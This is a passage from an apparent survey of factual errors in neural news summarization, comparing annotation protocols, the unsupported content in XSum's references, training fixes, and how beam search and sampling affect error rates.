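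The choice of which errors to count can change the rate even more. Laban and colleagues treated every accuracy error in the PolyTope data as an inconsistency, including omissions and additions. By that rule, 93.4% of the summaries are inconsistent, compared with 12.8% under the narrower rule in *QAFactEval*.

Papers that state the same counting rule can still report different rates. *TRUE* and Laban and colleagues both converted the SummEval ratings to yes-or-no labels, and both say a summary counts as consistent only if every annotator (in *TRUE*, every expert) gave it a 5. *TRUE* reports that 81.6% of summaries are consistent, while Laban and colleagues report 90.6%. Laban and colleagues' version has 1,700 summaries instead of 1,600, but even if the extra 100 were all consistent, they would raise the *TRUE* figure only to 82.7%. One of the two groups probably applied a different rule from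 the one it describes.

### From sentences to summaries

If each sentence has a probability $p$ of containing an error, independently of the others, the share of $n$-sentence summaries with at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This is the calculation behind the earlier figure of 27% for three sentences at 10% each.

Errors in a summary's sentences are probably not independent. A summarizer that gets the main event wrong may make an error in every sentence about it, and some articles are harder to summarize than others. For three-sentence summaries, a 10% sentence error rate could mean a summary error rate anywhere from 10%, if each faulty summary had errors in all three sentences, to 30%, if each had an error in only one.

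The same formula can also convert a summary rate into a sentence rate, which allows a fairer comparison of the two news datasets. In FRANK, 92% of the XSum summaries contain an error, about twice the 43% rate for CNN/DailyMail. But the CNN/DailyMail summaries have about three sentences each, so if errors are independent, a summary rate of 43% corresponds to a sentence rate of 17%. XSum summaries have only one sentence, so their sentence rate is also 92%, more than five times as high. If errors cluster in the same summaries, the CNN/DailyMail sentence rate would be higher and the gap smaller.

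For summaries of several sentences, the rate also depends on whether the majority vote is taken on each sentence or on the whole summary. If three annotators read a three-sentence summary and each objects to a different sentence, a majority vote on each sentence finds no errors, so the summary counts as correct. A majority vote on the whole summary counts it as faulty, because every annotator found an error. *TRUE* describes the first procedure for FRANK, and Laban and colleagues describe the second, although both report the same share of consistent summaries, 33.2%.

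### Ratings, rankings and crowd workers

Some researchers ask annotators for ratings or rankings instead of yes-or-no labels. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable ratings and rankings are in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. (This is Xiangru Tang, not Liyan Tang, who led the study of nine datasets.) The team took 100 articles from each news dataset, with summaries by BART, PEGASUS, BERTSum and ProphetNet, another pretrained encoder-decoder. Three crowd workers judged each summary under each protocol.

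In one protocol, workers rated factual consistency from 1 to 5. In another, called best-worst scaling, they picked the most and least consistent of four summaries. The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers scored the size of the gap between best and worst.

The table gives two kinds of reliability. Alpha measures agreement on individual summaries. For split-half reliability, the researchers divided the annotations into two groups and correlated the results to see whether the systems' ratings were similar in both.

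| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1–5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating, 1–10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Workers barely agreed on individual summaries under any protocol, but they were much more consistent about systems. Xiangru Tang and colleagues argue that consistency about systems is what matters for choosing a model. The split-half values are high, but they are less reassuring because they compare only four systems. On XSum, BERTSum's average rating was 2.79, and the others' were between 3.29 and 3.43. If two groups of workers both rated BERTSum well below the rest, their ratings would correlate strongly even if they disagreed about the other three systems.

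On CNN/DailyMail, the four systems' average ratings all lay between 3.86 and 4.02 on a five-point scale. When 43 workers repeated their annotations a week later, their ratings changed by 0.92 on average, almost six times the gap between the best and worst systems. Averaging over hundreds of ratings removes much of this noise, but the split-half value of 0.46 suggests that too much remained. Best-worst scaling probably did better here because it forces workers to choose between similar summaries.

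Neither protocol gives an error rate. Choosing the best and worst of four summaries doesn't show whether either one contains an error. Pagnoni and colleagues also tried rating whole summaries in a pilot study, but dropped the idea because annotators agreed less and the ratings didn't show where an error was.

Crowd workers can struggle with marking errors, too. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 of them mark errors in short highlights that language models had written from hotel descriptions. The researchers had run three pilot studies, recruited only native English speakers with good approval ratings and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. One check was a highlight that listed views across the Hudson River for a hotel in Dubai, and only 24% of the workers passed.

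Many workers marked text that contained no error. Experts from the hotel-search company trivago reviewed 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information in a long description marked it as unsupported. Two groups of workers also marked very different text. Their overlap was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical marks, and between 0.1 and 0.2 when the type of error also had to match.

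The workers marked an error in 42% of the highlights. If about half of all their marks were wrong, the true share could be closer to 20%. These texts are advertising copy, not news, and phrases such as "a local gem" make it harder to say what counts as an error, so the figures don't transfer to XSum or CNN/DailyMail. But news articles are also long, and a worker who gives up searching one for support would likewise inflate the count of extrinsic errors. FRANK's tests and continuous checks were a sensible precaution against this.

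### Pooling the datasets

Liyan Tang and colleagues combined their nine datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact. The original annotators had labeled words, spans, entities, sentences or whole summaries, and the benchmark converts all of these labels to a yes or a no.

FRANK and Maynez's data share about 1,000 summaries, which allows a rare test of whether different teams label the same summaries alike. The labels conflict on 98 of these summaries and agree on the other 90%. However, FRANK's workers called about 92% of the shared summaries faulty, and a majority of Maynez's annotators did so for about 90%, so chance alone would produce agreement on roughly 83%. Cohen's kappa is therefore only about 0.4, close to the value in the invented example above.

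Pooling also mixes older and newer models. Liyan Tang and colleagues therefore sorted the summaries into those from fine-tuned BART, PEGASUS and T5, those from earlier Transformer models such as BERTS2S, and those from still older systems. The oldest group supplies 73% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and the newest only 17%, so an error rate for the whole pool would mostly describe systems that researchers had already stopped using.

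The same imbalance makes automatic checkers look more accurate than they are. On CNN/DailyMail, the question-answering checker QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 80.3% on summaries by the oldest systems but only 61.6% on those by the fine-tuned models. Across all the checkers, the drop was about ten points. The older systems made more obvious mistakes, such as repetition, which are easier to detect. On XSum the results were mixed, and some checkers did best on summaries by the newest systems.

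Liyan Tang and colleagues decided against relabeling the summaries on a large scale, because having several versions of each dataset might confuse later researchers. Most summaries in the pool appear in only one of the original datasets, so nobody knows how many of their labels a second team would have changed.

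## Unsupported statements in the training summaries

In nearly every study so far, models fine-tuned on XSum made far more errors than models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. One likely reason is that XSum's reference summaries contain statements that the articles don't support, so a model trained on them learns to add such statements. Another likely reason is that the references share little wording with the articles, and rewording a text leaves more room for error than copying it. Both properties come from XSum's use of a story's introduction as its summary, so their effects are hard to separate.

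### What annotators found in the references

Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked 500 of XSum's reference summaries the same way they marked the models' summaries. Under the unanimity rule, 76.9% of the references contained something the article did not support. Extrinsic material appeared in 73.1% and intrinsic errors in 7.4%, and some references contained both. The annotators marked more extrinsic spans in the references than in any system's summaries. Each annotator marked an average of about 1.2 per reference.

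The opening sentence of a news story usually gives full names, places and dates, and the rest of the story refers back to them. XSum's input omits that opening sentence. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a BBC report that opens by saying that the football club Walsall have signed Luke Leahy on a two-year contract. The rest of the report apparently calls him only Leahy, so the model has to produce a first name that isn't in its input. PEGASUS generated the name "Paddy Leahy" and a three-year deal.

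In automatic counts, both XSum's and CNN/DailyMail's references contain names missing from the article, but CNN/DailyMail's do so less often. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, found that 79.0% of the named entities in XSum's training references also occur in the article, compared with 96.5% for CNN/DailyMail. They ignored dates and numbers and accepted partial matches, such as "Obama" for "Barack Obama". By this test, a third of XSum's reference sentences contain a name missing from the article, and so do about 3% of CNN/DailyMail's. Narayan and colleagues included dates and numbers and required the whole entity to match. They found at least one missing entity in 69% of XSum's references and in around 30% of CNN/DailyMail's, which are longer.

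### Errors in sentences that aren't copied

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) studies the effect of rewording by comparing systems that copy to different degrees. For each system, the researchers sampled 1,000 output sentences, leaving out any that copied a whole source sentence or an unbroken part of one. Five crowd workers judged whether each sentence made sense, and the researchers kept those that at least four found meaningful. Workers then compared 200 of the remaining sentences with the article. The faithfulness score is the average share of workers who called a sentence faithful.

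| Dataset | System | Three-word runs not in the article (%) | Faithfulness score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator | 13 | 70 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTSum | 39 | 95 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Bottom-up | 42 | 64 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Chen and Bansal | 50 | 68 |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 97 | 40 |
| XSum | BERTSum | 98 | 61 |
| XSum | TConvS2S | 99 | 39 |

Durmus and colleagues conclude that systems become less faithful as they copy less. This holds between CNN/DailyMail and XSum, but hardly within either dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, BERTSum uses about as much new wording as the bottom-up system but scores 31 points higher on faithfulness. A comparison between the datasets can't isolate the effect of rewording, because XSum's references also contain more unsupported material.

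The study also shows that the pointer-generator's error rate on CNN/DailyMail is low largely because the model copies. About 70% of its sentences there are straight copies, which the researchers excluded from the evaluation. Workers rejected about 30% of the rest as unfaithful. If all the copied sentences were faithful, about 91% of the system's sentences would count as faithful.

CNN/DailyMail sentences more often contradicted the article and XSum sentences more often added information that was not in it, as in the studies that sort errors by type. The bottom-up system gave the birth date of the world's oldest person as the date of her death. One XSum summary reported that the basketball player Lamar Odom had died in a helicopter crash, although the article said his condition was unknown.

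### One model made to copy more or less

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only how much it copies. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, did this with BART, fine-tuned separately on each dataset. During decoding, they multiplied the probability of a summary by a penalty for every run of words it copied from the article:

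$$\lambda_h = 2^{-n^2/h^2}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the copied run in words and $h$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $h = 4$, copying four words in a row halves the summary's probability, and copying ten divides it by about 76. Inverting the penalty rewards copying.

They scored abstractiveness from 0 (everything copied) to 100. The score combines the shares of one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the article with a measure of longer overlaps with gaps. For each setting, three crowd workers judged one randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 summaries. The workers had passed a qualification test, and the researchers kept checking their judgments on summaries with known answers.

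| Setting | CNN/DailyMail, abstractiveness | CNN/DailyMail, faithful (%) | XSum, abstractiveness | XSum, faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reward for copying ($h = 1$) | – | – | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| Reward for copying ($h = 2$) | 9.7 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| No constraint | 17.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 45.3 |
| Mild penalty ($h = 4$) | 43.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| Strong penalty ($h = 2$) | 70.8 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

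Each model made more errors with each step down in copying. But the XSum model was far less accurate than the CNN/DailyMail model even when both copied about equally little. The CNN/DailyMail model was right 76.7% of the time at an abstractiveness of 70.8, while the XSum model was right 51.7% of the time at 74.5. From trend lines fitted to these results, Dreyer and colleagues estimate that at an abstractiveness of 50, the CNN/DailyMail model would score 84.4% and the XSum model 56.7%.

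Without constraints, the models are 46 points apart. Making the CNN/DailyMail model reword heavily lowers its score by 14.5 points, and making the XSum model copy slightly more raises its score by 6.4. Together, these changes suggest that rewording accounts for about 21 points, or 45% of the gap. The trend lines give a similar estimate of 40%. The rest must come from another difference between the datasets, and the unsupported statements in XSum's references are the obvious candidate.

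This split is rough. The penalty can push a model into swapping synonyms, which is easier than condensing a story into a sentence, so the experiment may understate how much XSum's kind of rewording reduces factual accuracy. XSum's sentences are also longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. But the researchers restored the missing introductions to the XSum articles before workers judged the summaries, as Wang and colleagues had done. This makes the XSum model look better than judging against its actual input would.

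In the same paper, Dreyer and colleagues also directly varied the amount of unsupported material in the references. They trained two BART models on Multi-News, which pairs groups of articles with summaries by professional editors. Both models had the same references, but one was trained on the first 800 words of input and the other on the first 500, which leaves more of each reference without support. At equal abstractiveness, the estimated score was 68.9% for the 800-word model and 64.4% for the 500-word model. The drop is in the expected direction, but the 500-word model also had less input to work from when it generated its summaries.

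### Training without the unsupported parts

If bad references cause errors, removing them from training should help. Researchers have tried removing individual tokens or whole summaries, and using the model's uncertainty to guide removal.

Goyal and Durrett used their automatic checker to find unsupported words in XSum's references and left those words out of the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log P(w^*_t \mid w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1},\,D)$$

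The factor $m_t$ is 0 for a word that the checker flags and 1 otherwise. If the checker flags "2016" in the Goldsmith reference, training no longer rewards the model for predicting the year. On human-labeled summaries, the checker caught 84% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it flagged were actually supported.

Nan and colleagues deleted every reference sentence with a name missing from the article, which removed a third of XSum's training pairs. Narayan and colleagues applied a stricter test, which left 62,700 of 204,000 pairs, and had people rate the resulting summaries.

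Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, kept all the data but gave BART an extra option at each entity token, to reject it. If $r$ is the probability of rejection and $P$ the probability of the reference token, the loss for that token is

$$-(1-r)\log\frac{P}{1-r} \;-\; \alpha\log(1-r)$$

The second term stops the model from rejecting everything. If the model, leaving rejection aside, gives the correct token a probability of 1%, the ordinary loss is 4.61, but with $\alpha = 1$ and a rejection probability of 0.8 the loss falls to 2.53. Rejection can lower the loss only when the token's probability is below $e^{-\alpha}$, or about 37% here, so it would raise the loss for a token with a probability of 60%. The trained model never outputs a rejection when it writes a summary. The decoder uses the rejection probabilities to penalize doubtful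 candidates, which helps very little unless the decoder compares several candidates.

The table compares standard training with each alternative on XSum. Strict filtering has two rows, one for test articles that contain all the entities in their references and one for test articles that don't.

| Change to training | Human judgment | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping unsupported tokens | 37.4% → 46.5% of judgments "factual" | – |
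| Lenient entity filter | – | 45.6 → 45.4 |
| Strict entity filter, all reference entities in the article | 4.20 → 4.39 out of 5 | 44.7 → 44.1 |
| Strict entity filter, other articles | 3.15 → 3.37 out of 5 | 48.9 → 44.7 |
| Rejection | Better in 39.3% of pairs, worse in 23.3% | 45.1 → 43.4 |

The human judgments all agree in direction, but none of the samples is large. Goyal and Durrett's result comes from seven annotators and 50 articles. "Non-factual" judgments fell from 62.6% to 53.5%, so they still made up more than half of the total. Their comparison doesn't include ROUGE scores. The ratings for filtered PEGASUS also cover 50 articles per group, and neither improvement is statistically significant. The rejection study used 150 articles and left out pairs of summaries that shared more than 70% of their words, so its percentages don't apply to all articles. In another 20% of its pairs,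 annotators found both summaries equally non-factual.

Nan and colleagues had no human error ratings. Their filter raised the share of generated names that occur in the article from 93.6% to 98.2%, but a summary can be wrong even when all its names occur in the article. BART trained on the unfiltered data placed a cathedral in Surrey, which the article didn't mention. After training on the filtered data, it left out Surrey but said that a £7m project to save the building from demolition was set to go ahead. According to the reference summary, the cathedral was at risk of closure and had raised 90% of its £7m target.

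The small drop in ROUGE with the lenient filter is also misleading, because Nan and colleagues tested only on articles that passed it. With the strict filter, ROUGE-1 fell by 4.1 points on articles whose references contain entities the articles don't mention, which works out to about three points over the whole test set. ROUGE gives models credit for guessing what the journalist wrote, so much of that drop probably reflects fewer correct guesses rather than worse summaries. With standard training, PEGASUS scored higher on ROUGE for those articles than for the others, although people rated its summaries of them a full point less faithful.

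Some methods reduce errors by making the model copy more, which would make the two causes hard to tell apart again. *Learning with Rejection* found that loss truncation, an older method that drops the training examples with the highest loss, had this effect. Rejection didn't increase copying, since the share of word pairs not found in the article rose slightly, from 74.5% to 76.2%.

### How much of the gap each cause explains

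The experiments with BART suggest that rewording accounts for a little under half of the gap between the datasets. The reference summaries probably account for much of the rest, but the training experiments closed only a fraction of it. Goyal and Durrett gained nine points, while Dreyer's two models differ by 25 points at similar abstractiveness.

One reason may be that the repairs are incomplete. The entity filters don't catch invented events, and Goyal and Durrett started from a BART model already trained on the full XSum data. Even after training on strictly filtered data, PEGASUS invented the first name "Declan" for Leahy. The filtered references still use full names whenever the article does, so the model presumably learned to put a first name before a footballer's surname.

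Knowledge stored in the model can also override the article. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) tested this by replacing a name in the article with another. Models trained on filtered data did relatively well compared with other existing methods, but they still often wrote the original name.

Cleaning the training data also doesn't change the articles a model has to summarize. PEGASUS's ratings were about one point lower on articles that lacked some of the reference's entities, and filtering left that difference almost unchanged. An article is harder to introduce when its original introduction has been removed. Restoring the introduction would supply the missing facts, but the model could then copy it, and the task would no longer require new wording. A decisive test would need newly written summaries that reword XSum's articles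 without adding anything, and none of these experiments used such summaries.

### Whether a model should be faulted for imitation

By a strict count, the models' summaries are no less faithful than the journalists' summaries that likelihood training taught them to imitate. High error rates on XSum therefore partly reflect the dataset, and they are not a fair estimate of how often the same architecture errs on news articles in general.

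A reporter who adds a detail to the introduction normally knows it is true, whereas most of the older models' additions were false. For one XSum article about a planned cancer research center in Manchester, the reference summary mentions £12.8m of government funding, a figure missing from the article. BART's six most probable summaries were nearly identical, except that each gave a different amount, from £1.2m to £5m. BART had learned to include a sum of money in such a sentence, and its training had not taught it to leave the sum out.

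Imitation can't explain the intrinsic errors either. These appeared in 17–20% of the systems' summaries but only 7.4% of the references, a significant difference for all four systems. Some of the references' intrinsic errors may also be harmless. Maynez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a journalist who writes "President Obama" when the article mentions both Obama and the presidency but not that he is president.

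The rejection study suggests that models can avoid some extrinsic errors even when trained on the same references. On 240 of the BART summaries labeled for *Hallucinated but Factual!*, the model rejected 78% of the false or unverifiable entities but only 25% of the true additions. It also rejected 13% of the entities that the article supported. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut its rejection rate for all true entities from 15% to 7%, but also lowered the rate for false ones to 69%. Developers can therefore choose how often a model guesses, and a made-up £3.5m is due more to the training objective than to the journalist's £12.8m.

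## How beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling change the error rate

For the same BART model, the choice of decoding method alone can change the error rate on XSum by more than ten percentage points.

### From probabilities to words

Norvik Ferries, the invented company from an earlier example, canceled its sailings on Tuesday and planned to resume them on Friday. Suppose a model has written "Norvik Ferries canceled its sailings to Hesta on" and assigns these probabilities to the next word: 60% for "Tuesday" (the only correct option), 20% for "Friday", 10% for "Monday", 6% for "Wednesday" and 4% for "Sunday".

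Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step:

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w} P(w \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\,D)$$

Here $D$ is the article and $w_t$ is the $t$-th word of the summary. In the example, greedy decoding picks "Tuesday".

Sampling draws the next word at random, with more probable words coming up more often. Drawing directly from the model's probabilities would produce a wrong day 40% of the time. Developers can change the odds with a temperature $\tau$, which replaces each probability with

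$$P_\tau(w) = \frac{P(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{v} P(v)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature below 1 favors the probable words even more, and one above 1 evens out the differences.

Top-k sampling and nucleus sampling discard unlikely words before the draw. Both keep a set $V$ of probable words and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1:

$$P_V(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{v \in V} P(v)} \quad \text{for } w \in V$$

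Top-$k$ sampling draws each word from a fixed number $k$ of the most probable words. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. This set shrinks when one word dominates and grows when many words are plausible.

| Chance of each word (%) | Tuesday | Friday | Monday | Wednesday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 60 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
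| Greedy decoding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 39 | 23 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.95$ | 63 | 21 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Beam search follows several partial summaries at once. With a beam size of 2, it keeps the two most probable beginnings, extends each with every possible next word, and again keeps the two most probable results. From the set $B$ of candidates it has found, it returns the most probable one:

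$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w \in B} \sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\,D)$$

In the example, beam search first keeps both "Tuesday" and "Friday". Suppose the sentence nearly always ends after "Friday", so that a period has a probability of 0.95. After "Tuesday", the model divides its probability between a period and several ways of mentioning the crack in the hull, none of them above 0.30. Leaving aside the words they share, the sentence ending in "Friday" then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and any sentence with "Tuesday" has at most 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. Beam search returns the false sentence, although the model considers "Tuesday" three times as likely as "Friday". (Many systems adjust the scores for length, which could reverse this particular result.)

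### How small risks add up

Sampling is risky because a summary takes many draws. If each word has a 2% chance of introducing an error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 20 words is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

An XSum summary is about twenty words long. Over 56 words, roughly the length of a CNN/DailyMail reference, the chance would be 68%.

In practice, the risk of error varies much more from word to word. After "Norvik", the next word is almost certainly "Ferries", but the day of the week has a 40% risk of being wrong. XSum's summaries contain many such high-risk words because they are full of names, places and dates.

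The same arithmetic explains why developers exclude unlikely words. With $p = 0.95$, nucleus sampling discards words that together have a probability of at most 5% at each step. If they were kept, a 20-word summary would have up to a 64% chance of containing at least one of them.

Top-k and nucleus sampling can still produce nonsense, even though they exclude the least likely words at each step. Narayan, Simões and colleagues (2022), in *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation*, print two nucleus samples for an article about the footballers Eden Hazard and Santi Cazorla. One mentions "Santi Cazor halibut" and the other "Sportsmail's hovercraft reporters". Readers would notice these errors at once, but other errors sound plausible. Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues (2021), in *Focus Attention*, show a top-k sample about "the 2013 murder of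 Lebanese opposition figure in Dubai", while the reference summary describes the murder of a Hamas operative.

### Why the most probable summary can be false

Beam search doesn't sample randomly, but it still produces errors when the model gives an unsupported word a high probability. Training on XSum makes this more likely. In their study of training with rejection, Cao and colleagues argue that unsupported details in the references can "break" beam search, because the phrases that go with them, such as "has been awarded", become very probable. This explains why all six of BART's candidate summaries for the Manchester cancer center story contained a made-up sum. Choosing a different candidate would not have given a faithful summary.

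Cao and colleagues repeatedly doubled the beam size from 1 to 32 on XSum and scored the summaries with two automatic checkers. BART's error rates fell only slightly as the beam grew.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* that a wider beam search reduced errors more on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. Increasing PEGASUS's beam size from 2 to 10 lowered its error rate, as measured by Goyal and Durrett's checker DAE, from 11.4% to 8.2% on CNN/DailyMail and from 67.7% to 66.5% on XSum. Copying may explain the larger effect, because a model trained on CNN/DailyMail probably gives long copied passages a high probability, and a wider search is more likely to find them.

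Wan and colleagues also scored the faithfulness of all the candidates that beam search produced for BART. The best score rose clearly as the beam grew, while the score of the most probable candidate barely changed. Some of that rise is automatic, because the maximum of any noisy score increases with the number of candidates. But the rise may also mean that beam search finds more faithful summaries without ranking them first.

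### What entailment scores are worth

Each decoding setting produces a new set of summaries to check, so researchers often use an automatic score instead of annotators. Aralikatte and colleagues used an entailment score, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the article implies the summary. They trained the classifier on Multi-NLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence implies the other.

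The score's rank correlation with human faithfulness labels was 0.44. The sample was only 50 summaries, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.18 to 0.64. All 50 were references written by journalists rather than model output. Narayan and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of model summaries, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-L. Maynez and colleagues also found that entailment correlates with faithfulness better than ROUGE does.

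Correlations of this size make the score useful for comparing averages over thousands of summaries, but not for deciding whether a single summary is correct. An average score of 43.6 doesn't mean that 43.6% of the summaries are faithful.

The table shows Aralikatte's average entailment scores on XSum's test set. The beam size was 4, and the sampling scores are averages over ten summaries per article. RoBERTaS2S is built like BERTS2S but starts from RoBERTa, a later version of BERT.

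| Model | Beam search | Top-k, $k = 640$ | Nucleus, $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 43.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| RoBERTaS2S | 39.1 | 21.8 | 19.7 |

The decoding method matters much more here than the model. PEGASUS leads by 4.5 points with beam search, but its score drops by 16 points with top-k sampling and 21 with nucleus sampling. Aralikatte and colleagues also tried limiting the model to words that fit the article's topic and then using beam search. A version of PEGASUS adapted for this scored 33.6, well above the scores with either sampling method. But it produced fewer than three different summaries in ten attempts on average, while ordinary sampling produced a new one nearly every time.

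We can learn little from $k = 640$ about small values, because it removes only words that were already very unlikely. At the other extreme, $k = 1$ is greedy decoding. Even a small $k$ can leave a high risk of error. The T5 summaries that Gabriel and colleagues labeled in 2020 were generated with $k = 5$, which in the ferry example keeps all five days and leaves the risk of a wrong one at 40%.

Wan and colleagues ran a similar test for nucleus sampling by varying $p$. The table gives DAE's error rates for PEGASUS.

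| Setting | XSum (%) | CNN/DailyMail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 68.3 | 15.4 |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.1$ | 68.3 | 15.4 |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.5$ | 70.1 | 17.3 |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.7$ | 72.7 | 21.0 |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.9$ | 76.2 | 28.5 |

Nucleus sampling with a low threshold is almost the same as greedy decoding. Most of the added errors appear above $p = 0.5$. Top-k sampling should also approach greedy decoding as $k$ falls, but these results don't show how quickly.

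More recent models follow the same order, though some lose less. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) scored XSum summaries with AlignScore, another entailment-based measure. Their random sampling draws from the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Beam search | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
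|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 80.5 | 60.2 |

Size can't explain why Llama and DeepSeek lose less than BART and GPT-J. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as BART and twice as many as this version of Llama, yet it loses as much as BART. GPT-J and BART were both fine-tuned on XSum's references, while Llama and DeepSeek were only prompted to summarize. Fine-tuning on those references may have taught GPT-J and BART to spread their probability over many unsupported details. Llama and DeepSeek also went through reinforcement learning, which may have concentrated their probability on fewer words.

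### What human raters found

Human judgments confirm that sampling causes more errors. Narayan and colleagues had three annotators rate each summary from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 4 (entirely faithful). Switching from beam search to nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ lowered PEGASUS's average rating from 2.52 to 2.00 on XSum and from 3.78 to 3.08 on CNN/DailyMail.

These ratings cover only 50 articles from each dataset. To get hard cases, the researchers picked them at random from articles whose reference summary mentions at least one entity that the article doesn't. Ratings for ordinary articles would probably be higher, especially on CNN/DailyMail, where most reference summaries mention only entities that appear in the article.

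Wan and colleagues' results convert directly to error rates. Crowd workers rated sentences from BART's summaries of 200 articles per dataset as having no error, a minor error or a major error, and each final rating was the majority choice of three workers. The error rates in the table include both minor and major errors. Wan and colleagues developed the last two methods listed.

| Decoding method | XSum, error rate (%) | CNN/DailyMail, error rate (%) |
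|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 55.0 | 7.5 |
| Beam search, size 10 | 56.5 | 2.0 |
| Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.9$ | 68.0 | 18.5 |
| Beam search with ranking | 50.5 | 1.5 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 43.5 | 1.5 |

On XSum, beam search had three more errors than greedy decoding in 200 summaries, a difference too small to mean much. On CNN/DailyMail, beam search had 4 errors and greedy decoding had 15, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Nucleus sampling had the most errors on both datasets.

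Workers were told to judge one highlighted sentence at a time, so the CNN/DailyMail error rates would be higher for whole summaries. If errors were independent, a three-sentence summary would contain at least one error 46% of the time with nucleus sampling and 6% with beam search. Decoding may therefore matter more on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, where the error rate is already above 50% without random sampling.

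The XSum result for nucleus sampling may be flawed. In Wan's automatic tests, BART's DAE error rate on XSum is about 76% at every value of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9. At $p = 0.1$, it should be close to BART's greedy-decoding rate of 65%, just as PEGASUS and BART on CNN/DailyMail are close to their own greedy rates. The five results look like five runs of the same setting. That setting may have been $p = 0.9$, where PEGASUS also has an error rate of about 76%. If so, the human evaluation result stands.

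### Choosing among several candidates

If one candidate summary is more faithful than the rest, a separate scoring program might find it. Maynez and colleagues proposed using entailment scores for this and ran preliminary experiments. But the best reranker that Falke and colleagues had tried earlier, also based on entailment, increased the number of unfaithful top-ranked summaries by 3%, according to Wan and colleagues.

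Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, compared entailment selection with a simpler rule. For each article, BART wrote 77 candidates using beam search and temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling. The researchers then calculated an entity risk for each candidate, the percentage of its entities that don't appear in the article:

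$$\text{risk} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{entities in both summary and article}}{\text{entities in the summary}}\right) \times 100$$

Their rule picks the most probable candidate among those with the lowest risk. Spelling variants and other forms of a name in the article count as matches.

| Selection rule | XSum, with an outside entity (%) | XSum, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail, with an outside entity (%) | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 |
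|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search, size 4) | 52.5 | 45.3 | 3.9 | 43.7 |
| Most probable of the 77 | 61.2 | 40.3 | 20.6 | 42.0 |
| Highest entailment score | 55.0 | 40.9 | 12.9 | 43.6 |
| Lowest entity risk | 21.5 | 40.2 | 0.04 | 42.2 |

Selecting candidates by entailment score gave fewer summaries with outside entities than selecting them by the model's own probabilities, but more than ordinary beam search without selection. Adding sampled candidates to the pool apparently introduced more of these errors than entailment selection removed. Entailment selection may still have reduced other kinds of error.

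The most probable of the 77 candidates did surprisingly badly. If the pool included a summary from ordinary beam search, the beam search summary should usually have been the most probable or close to it. Perhaps the probabilities weren't comparable across decoding methods, because temperature and truncation both inflate the probabilities of the words they favor.

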